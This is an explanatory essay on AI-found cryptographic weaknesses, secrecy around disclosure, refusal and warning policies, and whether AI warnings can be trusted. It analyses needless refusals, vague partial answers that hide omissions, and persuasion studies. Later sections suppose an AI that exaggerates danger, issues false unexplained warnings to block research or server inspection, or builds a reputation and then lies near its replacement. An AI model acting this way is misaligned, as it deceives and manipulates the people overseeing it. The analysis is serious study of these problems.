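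Two days later, the NSA (2026) told operators of national security systems, which handle classified and military information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some systems in use. The same day, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a calmer statement for the public. Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the government's advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

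Many readers connected this warning with the lattice papers, and at first even specialist reporters could not tell whether the agencies were referring to them. NIST's statement of 3 December did not settle the question, because it named no weak algorithm. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found the weaknesses behind the government's warning, and that these were unrelated to the lattice papers.

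| Date | Sender | How urgent it sounded |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December | NSA, to national security systems | "Immediately accelerate"; a "significant threat" |
| 2 December | Three US agencies, to the public | No "immediate and widespread threat" |
| 2 December | Eight technology companies | Move "as soon as possible" |
| 3 December | NIST | Act with "urgency and care" |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | No immediate threat to the public |

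"Immediately accelerate" and "no immediate threat" seem to conflict, but both can be good advice. Suppose an organisation needs m years to replace its encryption, its messages must stay secret for s years, and attackers will be able to decrypt recorded messages in t years. The last messages it sends under the old system are exposed if

m + s > t

A shop is safe from an attack that is ten years away if it needs three years to switch and its customers' card numbers expire within four. Bellovin points out that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, so it would have to hurry even if the attack were 50 years away. Signatures are different, because a forger needs the attack to work while people still accept the old ones. But some devices have the old method built into their hardware, and the NSA warned that these may be hard to update throughout their lifetime.

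The reassurances were also narrower than they sounded, since neither ruled out that a rich government might soon attack a few valuable targets. Valsorda pointed out that a threat could be immediate but not widespread if only a few organisations could afford the attack. The companies' later sentence mentioned only the public.

### How the advice revealed the likely weak spot

The NSA's press release named no weak algorithm, but a longer advisory told operators which methods to look for and which they could use in the meantime. Valsorda published his interpretation the same day. His reasoning went roughly like this:

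1. The discoveries came from AI companies, and the NSA mentioned no progress in building quantum computers. A better quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without a machine to run it, so the attack probably works on ordinary computers.
2. The NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and the still larger P-521, and for a signature method called EdDSA. That covers the popular 256-bit curves, P-256 and Curve25519.
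3. The list also includes pairing-based cryptography, a specialised use of elliptic curves. The curves it uses have various sizes, but the number that sets the difficulty of the attack is usually about 256 bits long.
4. The other methods on the list have almost disappeared from the web, so their presence reveals little.
5. RSA is not on the list. Where operators cannot install post-quantum signatures yet, the NSA accepts 3,072-bit RSA or P-384, and sometimes 2,048-bit RSA for old equipment.
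6. The NSA now allows a hybrid of Curve25519 and the post-quantum method ML-KEM, which an attacker can break only by breaking both. It had opposed hybrids before, but this one is already widely available, so the change suggests that the agency is in a hurry.

Valsorda concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

The list alone is weak evidence. The NSA described it as a list of methods missing from its current and previous rules, and P-256 had been missing since 2015. An official who knew nothing about the discovery could have produced the same list from those rules. Matishak and Martin also stress that the guidance doesn't call any listed algorithm broken.

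The exception for 2,048-bit RSA is harder to explain. By the usual estimates, breaking it takes about 2¹¹² steps, while breaking P-256 takes 2¹²⁸, or 65,536 times as many. The NSA's earlier rules had required RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. If the agency accepted weaker RSA keys to accommodate old equipment, it could have accepted P-256 for the same reason, but it didn't. Perhaps officials were thinking of machines that can run only the shorter RSA, but a new attack on 256-bit curves would be a simpler explanation.

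Support from others is less independent than it looks. Bellovin relied on Valsorda's reading and added that the AI models had apparently made no progress on factoring, the problem behind RSA. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. This is real confirmation if the source had seen the finding, but outsiders can't tell. When *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026) summarised the affair on 7 December, the companies had still not identified the weak systems or the models that found the problem, or said whether they had both found the same weakness.

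The NSA revealed most of this through its temporary advice. Telling everyone to adopt post-quantum methods reveals only that something older is weak, much as Dan Kaminsky's 2008 fix concealed the forgery method he had found by making every kind of forged answer harder. But many organisations could not replace their signature systems in a few weeks and needed to know which old methods they could keep for now. Any honest answer would separate the stronger methods from the weaker ones. The NSA could have protected the secret by rejecting RSA and P-384 too, but those organisations would then have had nothing to use.

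The chemical plants would face the same problem if they had to wait six months for new equipment. If they used four cleaning methods and the AI said two were acceptable in the meantime, a poisoner would have only two left to investigate.

### What "broken" might mean

Cryptographers call a method broken when an attack is substantially faster than the method was meant to allow, even if the attack is still too slow to run in practice. The table shows how long various attacks on a single P-256 key would take an attacker with a million machines, each performing a billion steps per second. Only the first row describes a published attack.

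| Steps needed | Time |
|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ | about 11 quadrillion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | about 40 million years |
| 2⁸⁵ | about 1,200 years |
| 2⁷⁰ | about two weeks |

A cryptographer might call any of the last three rows "broken", but only the last would let this attacker read anybody's messages. VandeHei reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. That would fit an attack between the last two rows, but his wording is too vague to give a number.

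Most people could not make these distinctions, and the public advice conflicted. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that his company had been briefed, that the matter was "a big deal" and that he couldn't give all the details yet. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that he told organisations to assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said people were reading too much into the advisories. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that some experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to switch quickly.

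The price of bitcoin, which relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve for its security, fell sharply. The fall shows how frightened investors were, but it isn't evidence that the curve is weak, since most of them knew only what they had read. Google and Mozilla, which make the Chrome and Firefox browsers, brought forward their own moves to stronger encryption.

Vague warnings can also make people less safe. An administrator who hears only that "older encryption" is weak might replace RSA with P-256, because elliptic curves are newer. If Valsorda is right, that change would make the system less secure.

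### Reasons to believe the warning

Cryptographers had good reason not to rely on the NSA's word alone, given its earlier back door in a random-number generator. However, Edoardo Persichetti, who has done research in mathematical cryptography, called the agency's warning "quite rare" in an interview for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026). An agency that seldom issues warnings has not taught people to ignore it with false alarms, but people also have few past warnings to judge it by.

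*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and that the centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid. He risked his own reputation, which makes him more useful than an anonymous source. But his centre belongs to GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart and close partner. It is also unclear whether British mathematicians checked the attack themselves or only heard about it.

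Anthropic and OpenAI said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, and their critical systems sooner. Both had planned to finish several years from now. Outsiders can partly verify the change, because anyone who connects to a company's website can see which encryption it offers. The commitment is a costly signal, but not a very costly one, because the companies would have had to switch eventually and would lose only the extra cost of hurrying if the warning were false. They also benefit when people believe their models can do extraordinary mathematics. But the two are rivals, and an error would be more surprising if both had made it separately.

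Anthropic showed the lattice results to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new body of outside cryptographers, before publishing them. The group judged the results interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. It has published no verdict on the secret findings, so it has not provided the trusted public review this case needed. Soghoian believes that the experts who know about those findings have promised to stay silent. NIST's expression of confidence also apparently refers only to the lattice work.

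The best reason to follow the advice is that organisations already had to adopt post-quantum methods because of quantum computers, whether or not they believed the warning. In June, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to move their most important systems to these methods by 2030 and 2031. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) mentions an earlier deadline of 1 January for national security systems.

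Suppose a company must spend $10 million on the change by 2031 anyway, and finishing in 2027 would cost an extra $1 million. If an attack in the intervening years would cost it $50 million, the company should hurry whenever it thinks the chance of such an attack is above

1 ÷ 50 = 2%

If the warning were the only reason to switch, the company would have to count the whole $11 million, and the threshold would be 22%. An AI that can't explain a danger should therefore look for a remedy that people want for other reasons. If one of the safe ways to clean the tanks also saves water, the AI can truthfully recommend it for both reasons, and managers who doubt the warning may adopt it anyway.

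### What Anthropic had published in July

Five months earlier, Anthropic had fully disclosed two other attacks that its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One was the attack on the signature method HAWK, and the other was a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for people who already share a secret key. AES scrambles data in 10 to 14 rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to estimate the full cipher's safety margin.

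| Finding | Effect on systems in use | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK and shortened AES, July | None | The attacks |
| Structured lattices, November | None in practice | The papers |
| Undisclosed weaknesses, December | Some, but no "immediate and widespread threat" | Almost nothing |

All the results were published in full, but some were easier to check than others. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. Anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys and signs messages. The AES result is a subtler gain in speed. A computer can check a formal proof of such a gain, but human experts still have to check that it proves the right statement. Trail of Bits exploited a similar gap when it forged a proof that satisfied Google's program.

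Anthropic and OpenAI could have given the public better evidence in December without publishing their methods. If they could break a 256-bit curve, they could have asked outsiders to supply a public key and then announced the matching private key. If the attack was still too slow for that, they could have broken a smaller curve faster than any known method allows. Either demonstration would have confirmed which kind of encryption was weak, which was part of what they were hiding. They could also have used a zero-knowledge proof, as Google did in March, though the statement they chose to prove might have revealed just as much.

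The joint statement does not include a cryptographic commitment (a digital fingerprint of the findings), although Anthropic already publishes thousands of them for software flaws. A commitment would have revealed nothing about the findings, and it would let the companies show later what they knew in December. This matters more because they are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries.

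### Was the secrecy justified?

The case for withholding the attack itself is strong. Organisations can switch to post-quantum methods without knowing how the attack works, as was also true of Google's circuits. Replacing the old methods will take years, and publishing the attack would encourage others to make it more efficient before then. In the public competition that followed Google's announcement, participants halved Google's best score within four months. Intelligence officials also worried that China might steal the research, according to VandeHei.

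The argument depends on the secret lasting. Two companies found weaknesses separately while testing their models, so a third could do the same, especially now that it knows there is something to find. Shafi Goldwasser, who helped invent zero-knowledge proofs, argued that week for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because adversaries would make similar discoveries anyway. The companies cited her argument in the statement in which they declined to publish their methods. The two positions are compatible because researchers can keep looking for weaknesses and still be careful about whom they tell.

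Soghoian, a security researcher, is more critical. He complains that NIST, which sets the civilian standards, named no algorithms and did not link to its statement from its home page or news pages. Academic experts were mostly silent, which made the NSA the most useful source of technical information, even though many cryptographers regard it as hostile. He fears a hurried upgrade like the one before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. He cites the recent failure at the Federal Aviation Administration as an example of the disruption network changes can cause.

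He also asks whether the NSA already knew. If it had found the weaknesses earlier and kept them for spying, it could have spared everyone the rush by disclosing them. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal flaws it discovers, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new is some evidence that the NSA didn't know, but it isn't conclusive, because the NSA might not have told even a close ally about an attack it was using.

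The decision not to name the weak algorithm is much harder to defend than the decision to hide the attack. After 2 December, anyone capable of developing a new attack on elliptic curves could read Valsorda's analysis and conclude where to look, while ordinary administrators were left with conflicting advice. An attacker's remaining doubt has some value, as Craig Gidney argued about Google's proof, and naming the algorithm would have removed it. But naming it would also have told millions of organisations what to replace first. And if Valsorda's inference is wrong, people are abandoning a sound method for one that may be worse, with no official correction.

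### The request to stop looking

The NSA advised people to change their encryption and asked AI companies to stop searching for more weaknesses. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two anonymous sources saying that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. Anthropic had reportedly been waiting since October, and Google had nearly stopped its work in November. VandeHei was less sure that they had all complied, and the joint statement did not mention a pause.

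The same sources said the NSA was also considering three lasting restrictions. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, the agency would see significant findings first, and companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was right for the government to decide "who sees what when".

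Soghoian expects the effort to fail because foreign companies would carry on, and "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of the sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese AI only 90 days behind. If Chinese laboratories kept working on the same problems, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of that lead. The government might also classify work by cryptographers from other countries and forbid them to read it.

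The pause could also weaken confidence in the remedy, post-quantum cryptography. Valsorda found the lattice papers reassuring because they suggested that the AI companies had examined the new standards closely and found nothing worse than a theoretical attack. If those companies stop looking for attacks, people will be hurrying to install the new methods while some of the best-equipped researchers are no longer testing them.

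## How today's AI models decline and warn

When somebody asks a chatbot a dangerous question, the model has to decide what to reveal in seconds, rather than the months people had in the cryptography affair. It relies on rules and habits that its developer gave it beforehand. Anthropic and OpenAI have published many of these rules.

### What the published rules require

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) does the same for OpenAI's models, and its October 2025 version contains detailed rules on refusing. OpenAI added a section to the Spec called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" on 18 August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, which mention no change to the rules on refusing.

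| | Anthropic, January 2026 | OpenAI, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the model say that it is declining? | Yes | Usually, but a developer can make some instructions confidential |
| Must it say why? | No, if it thinks silence is prudent | Usually, in brief, but not if the user states an illicit aim |
| What if the reason is hazardous? | It can keep the reason to itself | It can keep hazardous policies confidential |

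Anthropic lets Claude withhold its reasons for not helping fully, but Claude must make clear that it is holding back. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's instruction that Claude be "transparent about the fact that it isn't helping", like a conscientious objector. If Claude helps only in part, it must say so rather than give a weaker answer and imply that this is the best it can do. Thezvi considers this a good rule for people too.

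OpenAI asks its models to explain more. They should usually "briefly explain why" they can't answer in full, then help as far as they safely can. If a user states an illicit aim, the model should simply refuse. For example, it may calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who only asks for the volume, but not for someone who says they want to buy enough explosives to fill it. The formula is in school textbooks, so refusing keeps nothing secret, but OpenAI objects that helping would implicitly endorse the plan.

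Nobody can override OpenAI's ban on giving hazardous details, but a company that builds a product on the model can switch off the guideline that the model should explain its refusals. If it did, its customers would get unexplained refusals even where an explanation would be harmless.

OpenAI recognises that explaining a refusal can be dangerous. It notes that detailed policies against revealing hazardous information "can themselves contain these information hazards". For example, a list of every chemical reaction that a model must not discuss would help a poisoner find a suitable one.

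A refusal can also reveal a secret. OpenAI imagines a model with a confidential instruction never to use the word "delve", and a user who asks whether its instructions include that word. "Yes" would reveal the instruction and "no" would be a lie, so the model should decline to answer. Declining protects the secret only if the model would also decline when it had no such instruction. Otherwise, the user can take a refusal as a yes. OpenAI allows a model to lie as a last resort, when a carefully constructed question leaves it no other way to protect confidential instructions.

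The AI that found the danger in the chemical tanks could face a similar problem. If it freely discussed nine cleaning methods and refused to discuss the tenth, the refusal would reveal which one was dangerous. Refusing to discuss all ten would hide the secret, but nine of the refusals would be needless. Lying would also hide it, but would damage people's trust. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest partly because, as AIs become more capable than humans, "people need to be able to trust what AIs like Claude are telling us" (quoted by thezvi in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*).

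### From flat refusal to safe completion

OpenAI used to train its models to answer a request fully if they judged it safe and refuse it otherwise. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this went wrong. OpenAI's model o3 refused to explain how to ignite a firework material from a distance when the request began "Tell me how to", but gave a detailed answer when a request for the same information read like an engineering exercise.

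Safe completion, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, judges the answer instead of the request. The model first learns from examples to answer harmless questions in full, to give only general guidance where the details would be dangerous, and to decline with a short reason and an alternative where even general guidance would be unsafe. It then practises on many prompts while automated judges score each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness (h) and for safety (s). The reward is the product of the two scores:

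r = h × s

The scores in this table are invented, for someone who asks the AI why a cleaning method is dangerous.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Open refusal with a safe method | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same, with a revealing hint | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

A flat refusal scores low, so the model learns to offer something useful. The helpfulness judge also gives credit for a clear reason, which encourages the model to explain its refusals. But in the last row, the extra helpfulness outweighs a small leak. That may be acceptable for most subjects. If a single hint could unlock a danger, however, the safety judge would have to score the hint close to zero, which it could do only if it recognized that the hint mattered.

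Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. Safe completion improved safety when the user's intent was unclear and made little difference otherwise, though it did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity. The researchers also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many ways besides safety training. On about 9,000 sensitive prompts from real ChatGPT users, GPT-5 was safer by 9 percentage points when intent was unclear and by 10 when it was malicious.

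GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of them could have done moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

On malicious prompts, safe completion raised the average helpfulness score by more than one point on a four-point scale. That gain is partly a result of the scoring. A flat refusal gets the lowest score by definition, and general safety advice earns a second point, so a model could gain a point just by adding such advice.

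Human reviewers, who did not use that scale, also preferred safe completion. In the controlled comparison, they judged 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for refusal training. They found its answers more helpful in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%. The reviewers had a good record on office work but were not necessarily experts in chemistry or biology, so they may have missed hints that a specialist would recognise.

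### Three answers about cleaning products

Suppose someone cleaning a bathroom asks a model whether two products will work better mixed together, and the mixture would give off harmful fumes. The model should normally explain the danger, since product labels already warn of it, but the question is a harmless way to test what each kind of answer reveals.

| Answer | What a careful user learns | What an ill-intentioned user learns |
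|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | Almost nothing, and may mix them anyway | The subject may be sensitive |
| "Don't mix them. The fumes could seriously injure you." | Why to stop, but not how to clean the bathroom | This mixture produces harmful fumes |
| "Don't mix them. Use the first one alone and rinse it off." | What to do, but not how serious the danger is | The mixture causes some kind of problem |

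The flat refusal reveals the least information, but it also protects the careful user less than any of the other responses. It would be even worse for someone who had already mixed the products and needed to leave the room.

The third answer is usually the best way to warn without explaining. It gives the user an easy way to comply, which the research on warning labels found to matter more than describing a worse injury. A poisoner also can't tell from it whether the mixture produces a dangerous gas or merely ruins the tiles. Its weakness is that the user may think only the tiles are at risk and try the mixture on an old bucket.

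### How people react to refusals

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the United States to rate a chatbot's answers. Each person rated answers to eight questions, for 3,840 ratings in all, and imagined asking four of the questions for a harmless reason and four for a malicious one. For a question about interesting experiments with household chemicals, they imagined being either a science teacher or someone who wanted to cause dangerous reactions.

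Four of the eight answers were complete. The other four were a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a refusal that offered related information, and what Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance. A partially compliant answer sounds cooperative but is deliberately vague, and gives no sign that anything is missing.

People liked complete answers best, even when they were playing someone malicious. Partial compliance came second, and it lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Refusals with an explanation came next, slightly ahead of refusals that offered related information. The motive people had been given made very little difference to their ratings.

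The kind of refusal they liked best is one that Anthropic's rules forbid, because it passes off a weaker answer as the best the model can do. In most cases it also breaks OpenAI's rule about explaining why an answer is incomplete. The teacher in the study might mistake a vague answer about household chemicals for a complete one and never look up the safety advice it left out.

Zheng and colleagues also found that nine leading models rarely used partial compliance, and that the automated judges developers use in training often ranked it last. They see this as a gap between training and what users want, but it could equally be good that users' ratings don't decide everything.

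The study doesn't show that people object to openness, because none of its answers combined useful general information with a plain statement that some details were missing, as safe completion tries to do. Repeating the study with such a statement added to the partial answers would show how much of their popularity depends on hiding the omission. OpenAI's reviewers compared open refusals of this kind with flat refusals and preferred the open ones.

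A larger limitation is that participants played a role and rated one prepared answer at a time. They reported how satisfied or frustrated they felt, not whether they would believe or obey a warning, and someone annoyed by a refusal can still leave the cleaning products alone.

Developers are now looking for ways to improve refusals without weakening them. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps the decision to refuse but steers the wording towards explanations and constructive alternatives. This might make refusals more useful, but researchers still need to test how people react to them.

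### Needless refusals as false alarms

A model that refuses a harmless question has raised a false alarm. As with warnings, false alarms can outnumber justified refusals even if the model seldom makes mistakes. Suppose one in 1,000 chemistry questions is malicious, and a model refuses 95% of the malicious questions and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million questions, it would refuse 950 malicious ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 91% of its refusals would be false alarms.

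Reliable current refusal rates are harder to give. Yuan and colleagues included harmless questions among their biology prompts to detect needless refusals, but reported average helpfulness instead of how often each model refused. A rate for o3 would also be out of date, since OpenAI planned to remove it from ChatGPT in August 2026. Any single figure would depend heavily on the questions asked. "How do vaccines work?", a question in *Let Them Down Easy!*, should almost never draw a refusal, but reasonable people will disagree about whether a model should refuse many questions on computer security.

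Models would make fewer mistakes if they knew why someone was asking. The nine models that Zheng and colleagues tested answered more readily when the prompt gave a harmless motive. But anyone can invent a motive, and OpenAI tells its models never to ask about intent to decide whether to refuse. Tiered access is more reliable than a stated motive, but it is too slow for someone about to mix two cleaning products.

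### Vague refusals and candid ones

A visible refusal invites people to try again. It confirms that the model has something to withhold, and another attempt costs almost nothing. Curiosity and reactance may tempt even people who had no use for the information. A model that slips once in 1,000 attempts seems reliable, but someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a good chance of seeing it fail:

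1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A model that starts each conversation afresh may not become suspicious over a long series of questions, as a human expert would, so its developer has to look for patterns across conversations. OpenAI mentions blocking particular requests and monitoring for unusual activity as precautions outside the model.

The main argument for vague refusals is that "I can't help with that" gives a poisoner much less guidance for the next attempt than a refusal that names the dangerous residue. Partial compliance gives even less, because a user who doesn't notice the refusal has no reason to try again.

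But vagueness also prevents honest users from correcting the model. If the model tells a pharmacist that a question about doses looked like a request for poison, the pharmacist can explain the misunderstanding or consult a reference book. After a bare refusal, the pharmacist can't tell whether the model saw a danger, misread the question or didn't know the answer. Users who don't know why a model refused also can't tell its developers that the reason was wrong.

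A model should always say when it is withholding something, because a careful user who mistakes a partial answer for a complete one could get hurt. It can usually name the general kind of harm too. It needs to be vague only about details that would help someone cause the harm, though in rare cases, such as the tanks, those details may include the kind of harm itself.

### Warnings that nobody asked for

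The AI in the chemical plant has to raise the danger itself, because no manager knows to ask about it. OpenAI also has rules for unprompted warnings, mostly about dangers that a model can see through a user's camera. If the scaffolding above the user looks unsteady, the model should speak up. If the user walks away from a lit stove, the model should wait until dark smoke rises from the pan, and OpenAI counts an earlier warning as a mistake. Waiting reduces false alarms but leaves less time to act.

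OpenAI also objects to a "warning without direction". Its example is a model that tells someone chopping vegetables that they are going to get hurt. The model should instead point out that their grip looks loose and suggest a video on handling knives.

These rules work because the user can check the warning by looking at the scaffolding or the knife. The managers could not check the tanks this way, because they would see no smoke or other sign of a problem however long they looked.

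OpenAI also tells its models to mention a concern briefly when a user seems to be making a mistake, and to respect the user's decision once the user understands the concern. A manager who has heard only "don't clean the tanks this way" doesn't understand the concern. If the manager carries on, the AI can't tell whether the manager is accepting a risk or doesn't believe there is one.

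## Warnings that no human can check

In the earlier cases, some expert could eventually judge the secret information. The CDC tested the botulinum toxin, a researcher in France rebuilt Google's circuits, and one of the designers of DES explained its tables. A more capable AI might find a danger that no chemist could confirm, even after reading the full explanation in a locked room. The AI's training might also have made it far too cautious, or given it goals that its developer never intended.

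### How bias limits what a warning can convey

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing to send it and the receiver can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much such a message can convey when the sender and the receiver want different things. In a simple version of the model, the AI sees a danger level d, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The managers want their response to equal d, while the AI wants it to equal d + b, where b is the AI's bias towards caution. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wants.

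If the managers believed whatever number the AI announced, the AI would add its bias, b, to get the response it wanted. Managers who expected this would subtract b, the AI would exaggerate more, and the numbers would soon convey no information. Crawford and Sobel showed that a sender with a known bias can still credibly reveal which of several ranges the danger falls in, but nothing more precise. Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired part of the proof in a *Corrigendum* to the paper, and the result still holds.

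Suppose there are two messages, "below c" and "above c". Managers who hear the first choose the middle of the lower range, c/2. Managers who hear the second choose the middle of the upper range, (1 + c)/2. The AI will use both messages honestly only if it has no preference between the two responses when the danger is exactly c. The response it wants at that point, c + b, must therefore lie halfway between them:

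c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2]

which gives

c = ½ − 2b

With b = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3 and the two responses are 0.15 and 0.65. An AI that sees a danger of 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, halfway between them. If b is 0.25 or more, the cut-off is zero or below, so there is no lower range and the managers learn nothing.

A third message wouldn't be credible at b = 0.1 either. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) derives the general rule that each range must be 4b longer than the one below it, which is 0.4 here. Three ranges would add up to more than 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the whole scale is only 1 long.

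| Bias b | Most messages the AI can credibly use |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.04 | 4 |
| 0.08 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, which conveys nothing |

At b = 0.1, the managers respond the same way to a danger of 0.31 and a danger of 0.99, so they do too much about the first and too little about the second. Even this crude warning removes 63% of the squared error they would expect with no warning. But the AI cannot credibly say that one danger is far worse than the rest, because the managers know it would use the strongest wording too often.

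The AI's bias can come from aims that most people would prefer to the listener's. If a manager counts only the plant's own losses and the AI also counts the neighbours' lives, the manager will see the AI as biased and discount its warnings.

Bias does less damage when an AI compares dangers. Suppose the managers will spend a fixed amount on ten dangers and ask the AI only to rank them. An AI that wants more caution about all ten equally gains nothing by ranking one too high, because that pushes another down. The ranking is unreliable if the AI has a special interest in one item, such as research that might lead people to replace the AI.

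Current AI models are more open than the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models the sender's role with various biases and collected 39,569 messages. Unless prompted to use ranges, the models usually reported the true level plus their bias, so a receiver who knew the bias could subtract it. The stronger models could often state the correct ranges when told how many there should be. They had little reason to use ranges, because the researchers' statistical receiver had already learned to interpret their messages, and vague messages would have left them worse off than candid ones. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) analyses advisers that learn from rewards. When such an adviser's aims differ from the receiver's, its messages never settle into a stable pattern, but they convey more information than the classic model allows.

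In both studies, the receiver could adapt to the sender. But managers who never find out the true danger level can't learn how much to subtract from the AI's warnings, and they may not know that the AI is biased.

### False warnings as a means of influence

An AI that people always obeyed could get almost anything it wanted by warning them against the alternatives. It could steer a company towards one supplier's solvent, stop research it disliked, or tell engineers that inspecting a server would be dangerous for reasons it couldn't discuss. Because it would withhold its evidence even when a warning was true, people couldn't tell when it had none. People living under the proposed atomic priesthood would have had the same problem.

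The rule of acting when p × L exceeds C makes this kind of manipulation easier, because the AI supplies L. If the AI says an accident would cost $10 billion, a manager who thinks there is only a 0.1% chance that the warning is true should spend up to $10 million. A dishonest AI can always describe a bigger disaster. Managers should therefore become more sceptical as the claimed loss grows, unless something besides the AI's word supports it. But they can't ignore every unexplained warning, because some may be true.

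There is now a lot of evidence that AI can change people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. In the study, 19 models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain, and the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims. One version of GPT-4o was most persuasive when told to argue with facts and evidence, but only 62% of its claims were then accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The paper estimates that an AI set up to be as persuasive as possible would shift opinions by 15.9 points on a 100-point scale and that 29.7% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 9.4 points and 16.0% for the average set-up.

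However, among models that received the same training for conversation, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Models that made more factual claims were more persuasive, but they also got more of their claims wrong. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making more claims, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell slightly but it did not become more persuasive.

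A year later, a team that included several of the same researchers published *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They found that AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for different groups of human persuaders. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no connection with whether listeners felt lied to. But the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months.

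The AI in these experiments could give reasons, so the results don't measure how readily people obey an AI that won't explain itself. Withholding the explanation should make an AI less persuasive, since the AI's advantage in the experiments came from the number of claims it made. But the AI at the chemical plant could still make dozens of claims about past accidents, other companies and its own reliability without revealing its secret. Managers could limit the number of claims by requiring short warnings in a fixed format. When the 2026 experimenters restricted the AI to human typing speeds and message lengths, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

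### Opening sealed warnings later

The AI could publish a cryptographic commitment to each secret explanation and reveal the explanation once the danger had passed, so that people could count how often it had been right. This assumes that someone can judge the explanation by then, perhaps a future chemist or an AI that people have better reason to trust. It also assumes that the explanations that are safe to reveal are typical of those that aren't. People may learn little about an AI's warnings of dangers as permanent as the one in the tanks from its record on repairable software flaws.

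A good record can also be part of a deception. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a receiver who doesn't know the sender's motives. The sender becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, but in some situations it then pays to cash in on that reputation. As a simplified example, suppose each honest warning is worth one unit to the AI, because trust gets it something it wants, and there is a 95% chance after each warning that people will consult it again. Staying honest is worth

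1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 units

The AI benefits from a lie that ends the relationship only if the lie gains it more than 20 units. If the AI expects its developer to replace it soon and puts the chance of another consultation at 50%, honesty is worth only two units to it. The same spotless record is therefore weaker evidence just before a replacement, or when the AI asks for something unusually valuable.

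People will have hardly any record by which to judge an AI's warnings of rare catastrophes. If 20 opened warnings all turn out to be correct, people can be 95% confident only that the AI is right at least 86% of the time. To be equally confident that it is right at least 99% of the time, they would need 299 correct warnings in a row. At one catastrophic danger a year, that would take about three centuries, during which developers would presumably replace the AI many times. People could build a record faster from minor warnings, but an AI planning to deceive them would be accurate about minor dangers too.

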